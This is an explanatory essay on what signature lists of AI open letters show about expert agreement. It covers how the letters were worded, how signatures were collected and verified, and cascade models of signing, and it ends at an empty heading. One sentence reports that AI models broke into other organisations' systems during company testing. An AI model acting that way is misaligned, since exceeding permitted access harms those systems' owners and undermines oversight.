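# Open Letters on AI: What Signature Lists Show About Expert Agreement

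## Open statements on AI and what people infer from them

An open statement on AI is a public text about artificial intelligence that people sign. It may be a letter, a set of principles or a single sentence. Since 2015, researchers, company executives and celebrities have signed a series of them, mostly about AI's risks and how governments and companies should control the technology. The organiser is the body that drafts or hosts the text and collects the signatures, and the signers are the people on the published list.

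Journalists, campaigners and organisers often treat the length of a list as evidence about expert opinion. They reason that if thousands of people signed, including famous scientists and even some well-known critics of alarm about AI, then the experts agree. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the speed of AI development, and Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that America's "AI architects" were converging on a "chilling consensus". Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* had earlier argued that a 2015 letter should be taken seriously because a large group of the people who know most about AI and robotics had signed it.

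Open statements on AI often use the terms "existential risk" and "superintelligence". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many people have signed statements on AI that concern neither.

### Kinds of statement

Signing a set of principles is the loosest kind of endorsement. The best-known set is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has 23 short items on topics from personal privacy to the control of self-improving systems. FLI, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, has organised more of the prominent AI statements than anyone else. One signature covers all 23 items, most of which describe an aim without specifying who must act or by when.

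A letter with a demand is more definite. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The demand follows several paragraphs of argument, and a signer can want the pause while doubting some of the reasons for it. In its answers to common questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent" and said it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible.

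A one-sentence statement leaves out the argument. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign it without saying how large the risk is, where it comes from or what anyone should do about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is also one sentence, but still calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Because the proposed policy depends on expert consensus, someone would eventually have to decide what counts as consensus.

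Signers of a pledge commit themselves to something, instead of or as well as asking something of others. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge rests on the premise that no one should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, and the institute lists 5,218 signatures for it. A pledge about one's own work restricts a weapons engineer much more than a philosopher, so signers' occupations matter when reading the names. Outsiders can also later compare what signers promised with what they did.

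Employee letters differ from other open letters in who may sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter that Axios reported on, is a statement from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. These signers know the systems from the inside and may have careers and shares at stake. The group is also clearly defined, since someone could in principle look up how many people the companies employ, which no one can do for "AI experts". However, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the day of release has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. Readers cannot tell whether those 267 train models or work in sales.

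Organisations have signed some recent statements. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described a letter of July 2026, coordinated by Microsoft, in which 235 companies defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Each of these signatures represents an organisation rather than a person, and Microsoft's researchers may disagree with a letter the company supports.

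### The two letters of 2015

The Future of Life Institute drafted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) for its first conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and made the letter public a few days later. The letter is short and mild. Signers recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and they pointed to an attached document with examples of such research. The "broad consensus" described in the letter is that AI research is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably grow. The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, although the attached document discusses the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems.

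The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter required little of its signatories, which helps to explain their range. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both warned for years about superintelligence, signed. So did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that one-sided coverage of the risks was damaging the field. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute, had circulated the text to find common ground between people like these. The list is good evidence that people on both sides thought safety research worth doing in 2015, but it is no evidence that LeCun or Etzioni shared Yudkowsky's fears.

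The list also grew. On 11 January 2015, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gave the number of signers as over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers. CSER's three founders had all signed. When AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor's note put the total at nearly 7,000, including many fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. By September 2026 FLI was displaying 11,251. "The signers" of this letter could mean any of these groups, and the first was by far the most specialised.

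The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. AI professors Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at IJCAI, a major international AI conference, in Buenos Aires. The ban would cover machines such as armed quadcopters that find and kill people matching set criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones for which a human chooses the targets. The signers granted that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owns the machines, but argued that it would also make going to war easier. Their main argument was that the weapons would proliferate. If one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, and since the weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, they would become cheap, reach the black market and end up with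 terrorists and dictators.

The signature counts for this letter separate researchers from everyone else. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others at the launch. Among the signatories were 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other endorsers as of 15 January 2016, which means researchers made up about 15% of the list. Tegmark had told a reporter that the letter was the AI experts who build the technology speaking up, and three thousand of them is a substantial number. But most of the people counted in the headline total, which news reports tend to quote, were not researchers.

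### The main statements from 2015 to 2026

The table below lists the most cited statements and a newer one. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 463 AI experts from 34 countries called in October 2026 for developers to air-gap AI models capable of cyberattacks (isolate them from outside networks) by default. They did so after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

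| Statement | Released | Organiser | What signers asked for | Latest signature count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research-priorities letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 (September 2026) |
| Autonomous-weapons letter | July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | 34,378 (by May 2026) |
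| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Adherence to 23 principles for AI research and use | 5,720 (April 2026) |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 (August 2026) |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing extinction risk from AI | No dated total available |
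| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence | 134,015 (September 2026) |
| Employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,324 (2 August 2026, Willison) |
| Air-gapping letter | October 2026 | AI scientists | Isolation of cyber-capable models by default, an international standards body and public incident reports | 463 (October 2026, dpa-AFX) |

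The release dates given here differ from those on FLI's site. The site's "published" date for the research-priorities letter is 28 October 2015, nine months after its release, and its date for the superintelligence statement is a month too early. The signature counts also need care. FLI's figure for the superintelligence statement was 134,015 in both June and September 2026, so either people have stopped signing or the counter has stopped updating.

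The totals are also hard to compare. The superintelligence statement has about a hundred times as many signatures as the employee letter, but only the superintelligence statement was open to the general public. The 463 names on the air-gapping letter may well be better evidence of what specialists think than the 134,015 on the superintelligence statement.

### Four claims that a list might support

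Expert consensus means agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of a defined group of experts. Many experts can hold a view without there being a consensus on it. When someone cites a signature list, the conclusion is usually one of these:

1. Some experts hold the view.
2. Many experts hold it.
3. Most experts hold it.
4. Experts agree on what should be done.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, head the list of signatories to the extinction statement. If the signatures are genuine, these two are enough to show that some serious scientists take extinction risk from AI seriously, regardless of how long the list is.

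The claim that "many" experts support a statement depends on how many experts signed it, not counting other signatories. The 3,037 researchers who had signed the weapons letter by January 2016 surely qualify as many, though the word has no threshold and people will differ about smaller numbers. Organisers have sometimes been careful to claim no more than this. FLI said that "many of the world's leading AI scientists" had signed the pause letter, and the stated aim of the superintelligence statement is to create common knowledge of a "growing number" of experts and public figures who oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Opponents of a rush can have it while they are still a minority.

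Showing that "most" researchers hold a view requires knowing how many people are in the group the list is said to represent. If there were 4,000 AI and robotics researchers in the world in early 2016, 3,037 signatures would be three-quarters of the field, but if there were 40,000, they would be under 8%. The weapons letter claims that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons", which may well have been true, but the signatures could not show it. The Axios report's summary of the worry, that progress may soon demand a slowdown no company can make alone, is fairly close to the employees' text. But its use of "consensus" is also unsupported, because 1,200 signatures do not show what the rest of the workforce thinks.

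A survey is better suited than an open letter to showing what most researchers think, because the people running it choose whom to ask and can report how many answered. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Whether that result holds for AI researchers in general depends on the sample.

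Even a large majority who share a worry may disagree about what should be done. People who are equally afraid of losing control of AI could want a six-month pause, a prohibition, better containment or just more research, and the table has a statement for each. A list does show that its signers were willing to back a particular request in public, but how much we can infer from that depends on the request. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, language that Fortune (2026) called "notably careful and slightly vague". Both people who want to slow down now and people who only want the option could sign that.

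FLI itself has inferred a shared remedy from a shared worry. Near the top of the pause letter, it quoted the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles, which state that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth and that people should plan for it with commensurate care. It then wrote that this planning was not happening and called for the pause. The Asilomar signers had endorsed the need for care, but nobody had asked them in 2017 whether the laboratories of 2023 were falling short of it or whether a six-month halt was the answer.

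## How organisers word a statement, gather names and check them

Organisers of open statements on AI tend to work in roughly the same order. They draft a text, show it privately to prominent people, publish it with those people's names on top, open a form for everyone else, check the entries and display a running total. Each step brings the organiser reach or credibility, and affects which names appear on the list and how much a reader can infer from them. The pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of May 2023 show how this works.

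### Drafting

A small group usually writes the text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signers had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign. This process is quick and leaves the organiser in control of the message, but nearly everyone on the list could only accept or decline the finished text. A signature therefore shows only that the person found the letter close enough to their own view, or useful enough, to sign.

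Some organisers let interested parties help with the wording. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employee letter of July 2026. Employees probably take less risk in signing a text that their employer has already seen and influenced, but its requests may also be more modest than the most worried of them would like.

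The pause letter is about 600 words long. It opens by claiming that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society, and describes the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". It then asks four rhetorical questions about machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. Next it demands the six-month pause, which should include all key actors and be verifiable by outsiders. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols under which systems would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also makes seven requests involving policymakers, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding for safety research.

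The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained some of what it had in mind only after the letter came out. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In FAQs dated 31 March, FLI suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. It also said it was assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come sooner than many expected. The FAQs included a disclaimer that these answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. FLI published its policy recommendations on 12 April.

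The letter's text also changed. At launch, the only system it named for a pause was "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and the phrase is missing from the version the Future of Life Institute now hosts. The earliest signers endorsed a slightly different letter from the one their names now appear under.

### Removing reasons and remedies

Every claim or demand in a statement gives a potential signer something to object to. Suppose a text makes five claims, and 80% of the people approached accept each one, independently of their views on the others. Only about 33% (0.8⁵) would accept all five, while 80% would accept a text with just one of them. The real loss is smaller because objections overlap, since someone who doubts that AI is dangerous will probably also reject a pause, and because people sometimes sign texts they only partly agree with.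 An organiser who wants a wide range of signers still has good reason to cut claims and demands.

Critics objected to both the pause letter's reasons and its remedy. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four AI experts had expressed concern about the letter's use of their work. One critic, the linguist Emily Bender, co-wrote the first paper the letter cites. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported her argument that her research was about the harms of current language models, not about AI becoming too powerful. Altman objected to the remedy because he thought the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

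The Center for AI Safety avoided both problems by leaving the reasons and the remedy out of its 22-word statement. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw broader agreement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave similar reasons in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), saying that the core message of a longer statement can get lost and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the statement would lead others to think about policies that could reduce the risks.

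| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Reasons given | Propaganda, job losses, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | None |
| Works cited | More than a dozen | None |
| Who should act | AI laboratories, independent experts, governments | Not specified |
| What they should do | Pause training for at least six months, write safety protocols, regulate | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |

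The Center for AI Safety also had a social aim for its *Statement on AI Risk*. It explained in the introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted a succinct statement to overcome this obstacle and open up discussion, and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures share the concern. Tegmark had wanted something similar from the pause letter. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago* (2023), he said he had wanted people to feel safe voicing their concerns.

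The short extinction statement attracted people who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. Executives whose companies were training their next models could hardly sign a demand to stop, but the extinction statement didn't require them to change any plans. Meyer thought the absence of concrete actions that might limit the companies' options was "no doubt a big draw".

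However, other things besides the wording changed between March and May, so comparing the two lists can't isolate its effect. Geoffrey Hinton signed only the extinction statement. He had held back from criticising any company while he worked for Google, which he left shortly before the statement came out, so he might not have signed even a 22-word text in March. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the best-known signers of the pause letter, were not on the extinction statement at its launch, although signing it would have committed them to less. Shortening the text seems to have both widened and changed the mix of signers.

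Even a single sentence excludes some people, since nobody who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible could sincerely call reducing it a priority on a par with nuclear war. But someone who puts the risk at 1% and wants more research could sign the same sentence as someone who puts it at 50% and wants a ban.

### Approaching prominent people first

Before the launch, organisers contact people whose names will attract attention. FLI circulated the pause letter under embargo, an agreement not to publicise a text before a set time. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and Vice gave 28 March as the day of publication, so people had almost a week to sign privately. Private signing protects the first signers from standing alone, because each can find out who else has agreed before the public knows the letter exists.

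Famous signers help the organiser most in the press. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signers. It named Musk and Wozniak first, then the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, and a co-founder of Pinterest. Six months later, MIT Technology Review still introduced the letter as the work of famous signers, citing Musk, Wozniak and Bengio. Most readers probably learned only a few names and a total, and may well have assumed that the other signers were similar.

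Organisers also choose the order of the names. CAIS's list is not alphabetical and begins with Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so the first screen shows two of the most cited computer scientists and the heads of three leading laboratories. Further down are a musician, an Apollo astronaut and a former prime minister of Nepal. Readers who stop at the top will think the list is more specialised than it is.

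When organisers approach people privately, readers also can't see how many refused. A launch list of eight eminent researchers looks the same whether the organiser wrote to ten or four hundred. The first signatories are not always independent of the organiser, either. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, but FLI had also consulted them on its text, so their signatures can hardly count as outside endorsements of it.

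### How early names bring in later ones

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the effect of early joiners in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example was a riot, but the model fits anything people hesitate to do alone. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they do, which depends on what they expect to gain or lose. A tenured professor who has written about AI risk for years might sign first, while a junior researcher who fears looking foolish might wait for a hundred names.

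Take five researchers:

- Ana has a threshold of 0 and will sign alone.
- Ben has a threshold of 1.
- Chloe has a threshold of 2.
- Dev has a threshold of 3.
- Eva has a threshold of 4.

Suppose five people will each sign a letter once they see a certain number of names on it. This threshold is 0 for Ana, 1 for Ben, 2 for Chloe, 3 for Dev and 4 for Eva. Ana signs first, the others follow in turn, and the list reaches five names. If Ben's threshold were 2 instead, the list would stop at Ana, because everyone else would need to see at least two names. The average threshold would have risen only from 2 to 2.2, but an observer who compared the two lists would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first group was far more worried about AI than the second.

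An organiser can change the result by privately persuading cautious Ben to sign before the launch. The list then opens with two names, Chloe signs, and Dev and Eva follow. All five are on the list again, and one conversation has produced four of the signatures. In this version of the model every name counts equally, but a name such as Hinton's probably reassures a hesitant researcher more than a stranger's does, which is why organisers work so hard to get the first few.

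People who join only after enough others have joined may have held the same opinion all along. Economists have also studied people who change their judgment because of what others did. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. An information cascade starts when the earlier decisions outweigh a newcomer's private evidence, so the newcomer copies them.

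Two signatures can be enough to start a cascade, in which later researchers sign whatever their own evidence shows. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each researcher's private evidence is right two times in three. The first researcher signs if her evidence favours the claim. The second signs if his evidence agrees, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, since the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If both have signed, a third researcher whose evidence points against the claim should sign anyway, because the two signatures and her own evidence together still give the claim a 5 in 9 chance of being true. Everyone after her faces the same calculation, so the list can grow to thousands of names while resting on the evidence of the first two people. If the claim is false, the chance that the first two both sign and start a cascade is 2 in 9, or about 22%.

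Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, found that people do behave like this in experiments. Each subject in turn saw one ball drawn privately, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed which of two urns the ball had come from. Cascades formed in most rounds where the order of the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

Unlike these subjects, real signers can read the text, talk to colleagues and take weeks to decide, and a specialist's own knowledge may outweigh any number of other people's signatures. Real signers also see less than the people in the model do, because a published list shows who signed but not who considered signing and declined. Someone who doesn't allow for the refusals will give a long list too much weight.

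Whether this makes a list misleading depends on why the later signers joined. If CAIS was right that people kept quiet because the subject was awkward, early names would have freed others to state a view they already held, and the list would have become a better guide to private opinion as it grew. If people signed because they assumed Hinton must know, the list would have become less reliable. A reader cannot tell from the names which of these happened. In both cases the later signatures are not independent of the earlier ones, so a reader should not treat a thousand signatures as a thousand separate judgments.

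### The public form and the false signatures

After the launch, organisers collect large numbers of signatures through a public form. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used its newsletter, which then had more than 25,000 subscribers, to invite readers to join its call alongside Bengio, Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Signing takes about a minute and has no downside for most people. A form that accepts everyone also accepts people pretending to be someone else, as FLI discovered within hours.

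Brandon Gorrell reported in the online publication Pirate Wires that the names of Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Altman's name was especially surprising because he appeared to be calling on his own company to stop work. Gorrell emailed FLI, and its vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name appeared again once the letter was public and spreading on Twitter. The rapper Ja Rule's name then appeared near the top too.

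Vice found more false entries, including those for the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Xi's entry gave his country as the "Poeple's Republic of China" and listed several of his decorations, which made readers suspicious. LeCun's was harder to spot because an AI researcher might plausibly have signed. He learned his name was listed before FLI removed it.

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute blamed a leak, saying that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media and that people had maliciously added names before the institute was ready to publish widely. The leak explains the timing of the trouble, but not why submitted names could appear on the page before anyone had checked them. The organisers of an earlier online petition had checked in every hour or two and read each name before adding it, which kept out a number of fakes. One of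 them estimated that checking by email would have delayed the prominent names by 6 to 48 hours.

FLI then stopped displaying new signatures until its vetting had caught up, though it kept collecting them. In a notice above the list, FLI explained this and said it had "independently and directly verified" the signatures near the top. According to Gorrell, a Reuters reporter also confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio and Harari. A day after the launch reports, Fortune (2023) noted that nobody from OpenAI had signed but that vetting was still going on.

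The press reports name five false signers, under half a percent of the roughly 1,100 on the list at the time. The true number is probably higher, because journalists look up famous names and few readers would notice an invented software engineer. The damage to trust was also out of proportion to the number of false names. Several people working in AI told Gorrell privately that they were shocked by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it". Altman and Gates, whose signatures on this list were false, both signed the extinction statement two months later.

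### What the checks can confirm

On the signatories page for its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes how it checks signatures. Every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of FLI's data vetting team. FLI labels a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has publicly declared online that they signed.

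A reply to an email shows that somebody controls the address, but if the address is a personal one, the reply is weak evidence of who that person is or whether they hold the job they listed. A duplicate filter catches repeated entries but may miss one person who uses two addresses. Direct contact is much stronger evidence, but it takes so much more work that organisers can realistically do it for only some of the names. A missing "verified" label means only that FLI has not taken this extra step, and the signature may still be genuine.

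CAIS checked names before publishing them. Signers had to confirm a work email address, which, unlike a private address, ties a name to an employer. Some genuine signers overlooked the confirmation message, so CAIS made it more noticeable and told people on the form to expect it. Staff then investigated confirmed entries that still seemed doubtful. They also decided which signers were prominent enough to list, because CAIS thought a minimum standard would give the statement more authority.

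The delay annoyed some supporters. One had persuaded people to sign, could not find their names on the list, and wondered whether the organisers were competent. He also argued that an academic would benefit more from learning which colleagues at their own university had signed than from seeing Hinton's name. Granovetter's model supports the complaint, since a signature nobody can see does not help anyone else reach their threshold. CAIS accepted slower growth, and at its launch it avoided the embarrassment FLI had suffered in March.

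A list the organiser has filtered this way also needs careful reading. The Center for AI Safety labels nearly every signer as either an AI scientist or another notable figure. It counts a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI scientist, and several professors of computer science as other notable figures. The labels are mostly sensible, but the number of "AI scientists" on the page doesn't measure how many experts signed. The date of a count also matters, because the list has changed since the launch. Meyer noted then that nobody from Meta had signed, but the list now includes a research scientist from Meta AI as well as the marketing director.

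### Why the totals for the pause letter differ

The last step is to display a running total of signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, an index of its campaigns, shows a counter beside most letters and invites visitors to sign the most important ones. A high number reassures newcomers that they won't be signing alone, so the counter also helps recruit signatories.

Published totals for the pause letter in its first week differ by a factor of almost thirty. Fortune counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 on 31 March. Vice put the figure at over 30,000 that same week. In its FAQs, FLI claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. Those two groups together would exceed the Reuters total, but FLI updated the page over time and may have added the numbers later.

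The figures probably differ because people were counting different things. Fortune and Reuters seem to have used the names visible on the page, which FLI had stopped adding to, while Vice's figure probably included everyone who had filled in the form. The same distinction would explain why the later totals differ. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that more than 30,000 people had signed, and FLI's counter shows 31,810, but other writers have put the total at over 50,000. If 50,000 is the number of forms submitted and 31,810 the number that passed FLI's checks, then more than a third of the entries were duplicates, fakes or unconfirmed signatures.

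## The Asilomar principles and the critics who signed them

The Asilomar principles had many more contributors than the pause letter, most of whose signers had no say in its text. In January 2017 FLI brought researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a conference on beneficial AI at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California. They debated a draft and voted on it before FLI put the result online for anyone to sign. The signers include Yann LeCun, Dan Weld and other AI researchers who were sceptical of warnings about superhuman AI. Because of the vote and these names, the principles look like better evidence of expert consensus than most open statements on AI.

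The signatures discussed here all belong to the 2017 list. A newer document with a similar name, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), presents principles that a different conference's secretariat adopted at the same venue.

### From a long list to 23 principles

In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes how it drafted the principles. It first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. It then shortened the list by looking for overlaps and simplifying. Before the conference, it surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additional principles, and it revised the list heavily in response.

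At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised list and wrote detailed feedback. They added several principles, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

This process gave attendees far more influence than the pause letter gave its signers. An attendee who disliked a principle could propose different wording or vote against it. But most later signers were not at the conference and had to accept or decline the finished list, like the signers of any other statement.

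The process also favoured wording that few people would object to. Suppose 70% of attendees support requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, while 95% support requiring systems to be safe "where feasible". Only the weaker version passes. Under the actual Safety principle, AI systems should be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". FLI did not say in its account whether that qualification was needed to reach 90%, or which proposals failed. A list of the rejected proposals would show more about where the attendees disagreed than the 23 adopted principles do.

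### What 90% of the attendees means

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), an academic critique of the principles, puts attendance at Asilomar at over 1,000, while other accounts say more than 100. The lower figure is much more plausible for an invitation-only event that lasted two and a half days and used small discussion groups. Blue and Hogan also call it a workshop. They may have added a zero, or confused the attendees with the roughly 1,200 researchers who had signed the principles by 2018. If about 100 people took part, 90% support means about 90 people, or fewer if some attendees skipped the survey.

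The conference attendees came from a range of fields, so they were not a sample of AI researchers. Scott Alexander, who described the event in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on his blog Slate Star Codex, had told the organisers he was unqualified to attend because he had never programmed anything more complicated than "Hello World". They replied that they wanted people from diverse fields. He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. Most attendees were American or European, and they realised during the conference that they lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

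A mixed group like this can reach 90% even if support among its AI researchers is lower. Suppose 60 of 100 attendees were AI researchers, and all ten opponents of a principle were among them. Support among the researchers would then be 50 out of 60, or 83%. If the opponents were philosophers and economists instead, support among the researchers would be higher than 90%. FLI's account doesn't break down the vote by profession.

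The threshold also applied to each principle separately. With 100 attendees and exactly 90% support for every principle, there would be ten objections to each, or 230 in total. What this implies about support for the whole list depends on who objected:

- If the same ten people objected every time, the other 90 accepted all 23 principles.
- If each person's objections were independent of one another, only about 9% (0.9²³) accepted all of them.
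- If the objections were spread as evenly as possible, every attendee rejected at least two principles and nobody accepted the whole list.

Actual agreement was probably higher than in the last two cases, because some principles must have had more than 90% support, and people who object to one principle often object to others. Still, the vote didn't measure how many attendees accepted the whole list. Signing did commit people to all 23 principles at once, but it was optional, so those who disliked the list could choose not to sign.

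### What a sceptic had to accept

FLI divided the principles into five on research issues, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Existential risk and superintelligence each appear in only one principle. Researchers who cared mainly about privacy, autonomous weapons or sharing the economic benefits of AI had plenty of reasons to sign, as long as they found none of the longer-term principles unacceptable.

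The five longer-term principles are the most likely to put off a sceptic who thinks that AI will almost certainly never cause human extinction and that superintelligence is at least centuries away. But all five contain wording that such a sceptic can accept.

The Capability Caution principle begins "There being no consensus", and recommends avoiding "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This makes it rather strange evidence for a consensus about advanced AI. A sceptic can sign it and still believe that superintelligence is very unlikely, as long as they aren't certain. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI this century at 5% can sign, as can someone who puts it at 95%. However, there is no matching principle against assuming that AI will soon outperform people, an omission a sceptic might reasonably notice.

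The pause letter quoted the Importance principle, which calls for planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" because the technology could profoundly change life on Earth. To agree, a sceptic has to accept only that such a change is possible, even if it would be good or is far off. People who expect AI to transform medical research and people who expect it to kill everyone can both agree that it could be profoundly important.

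The Asilomar principle on risks requires that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For a world population of 8 billion, a signer who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million would expect 800 deaths on average, and a signer who puts it at 10% would expect 800 million. The first could think that a few researchers are enough, while the second could want governments to treat the problem like a war, and both would be following the principle. A sceptic does have to accept that existential risks belong in a list of things to plan for, which is a real concession, but a small one if the probability is low enough.

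**Recursive Self-Improvement.** This principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It is the most demanding of the five for anyone who expects such systems, but a sceptic who thinks nobody will ever build one can also agree to it, since on that view it has no practical consequences.

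People can sign a conditional principle without agreeing on how to apply it if its condition comes true. In July 2026 the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to pace automated AI development, so for them the problem was no longer hypothetical. The people who signed the Asilomar principles in 2017 might disagree about whether a model that helps engineers build its successor counts as "designed to recursively self-improve", or about which measures are strict enough.

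Under the Common Good principle, anyone developing superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit humanity as a whole, not a single state or organisation. An enthusiast can sign and start building, believing that their project qualifies. Someone who wants a ban can sign because they think no project could qualify, and a sceptic can sign because they don't expect superintelligence to be built. FLI's 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition until certain conditions hold, which makes it far harder for people with all three views to sign.

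None of the five principles requires a signer to say that superintelligence is likely or close, or that the risk of extinction is large. LeCun and the people most worried about AI disagree about these claims, so the list is a poor test of whether people accept the case for existential risk from AI. Someone who thought that AI safety was a waste of money, or that a single country should control superintelligence, would still have trouble signing.

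### LeCun, Weld and other signers with doubts

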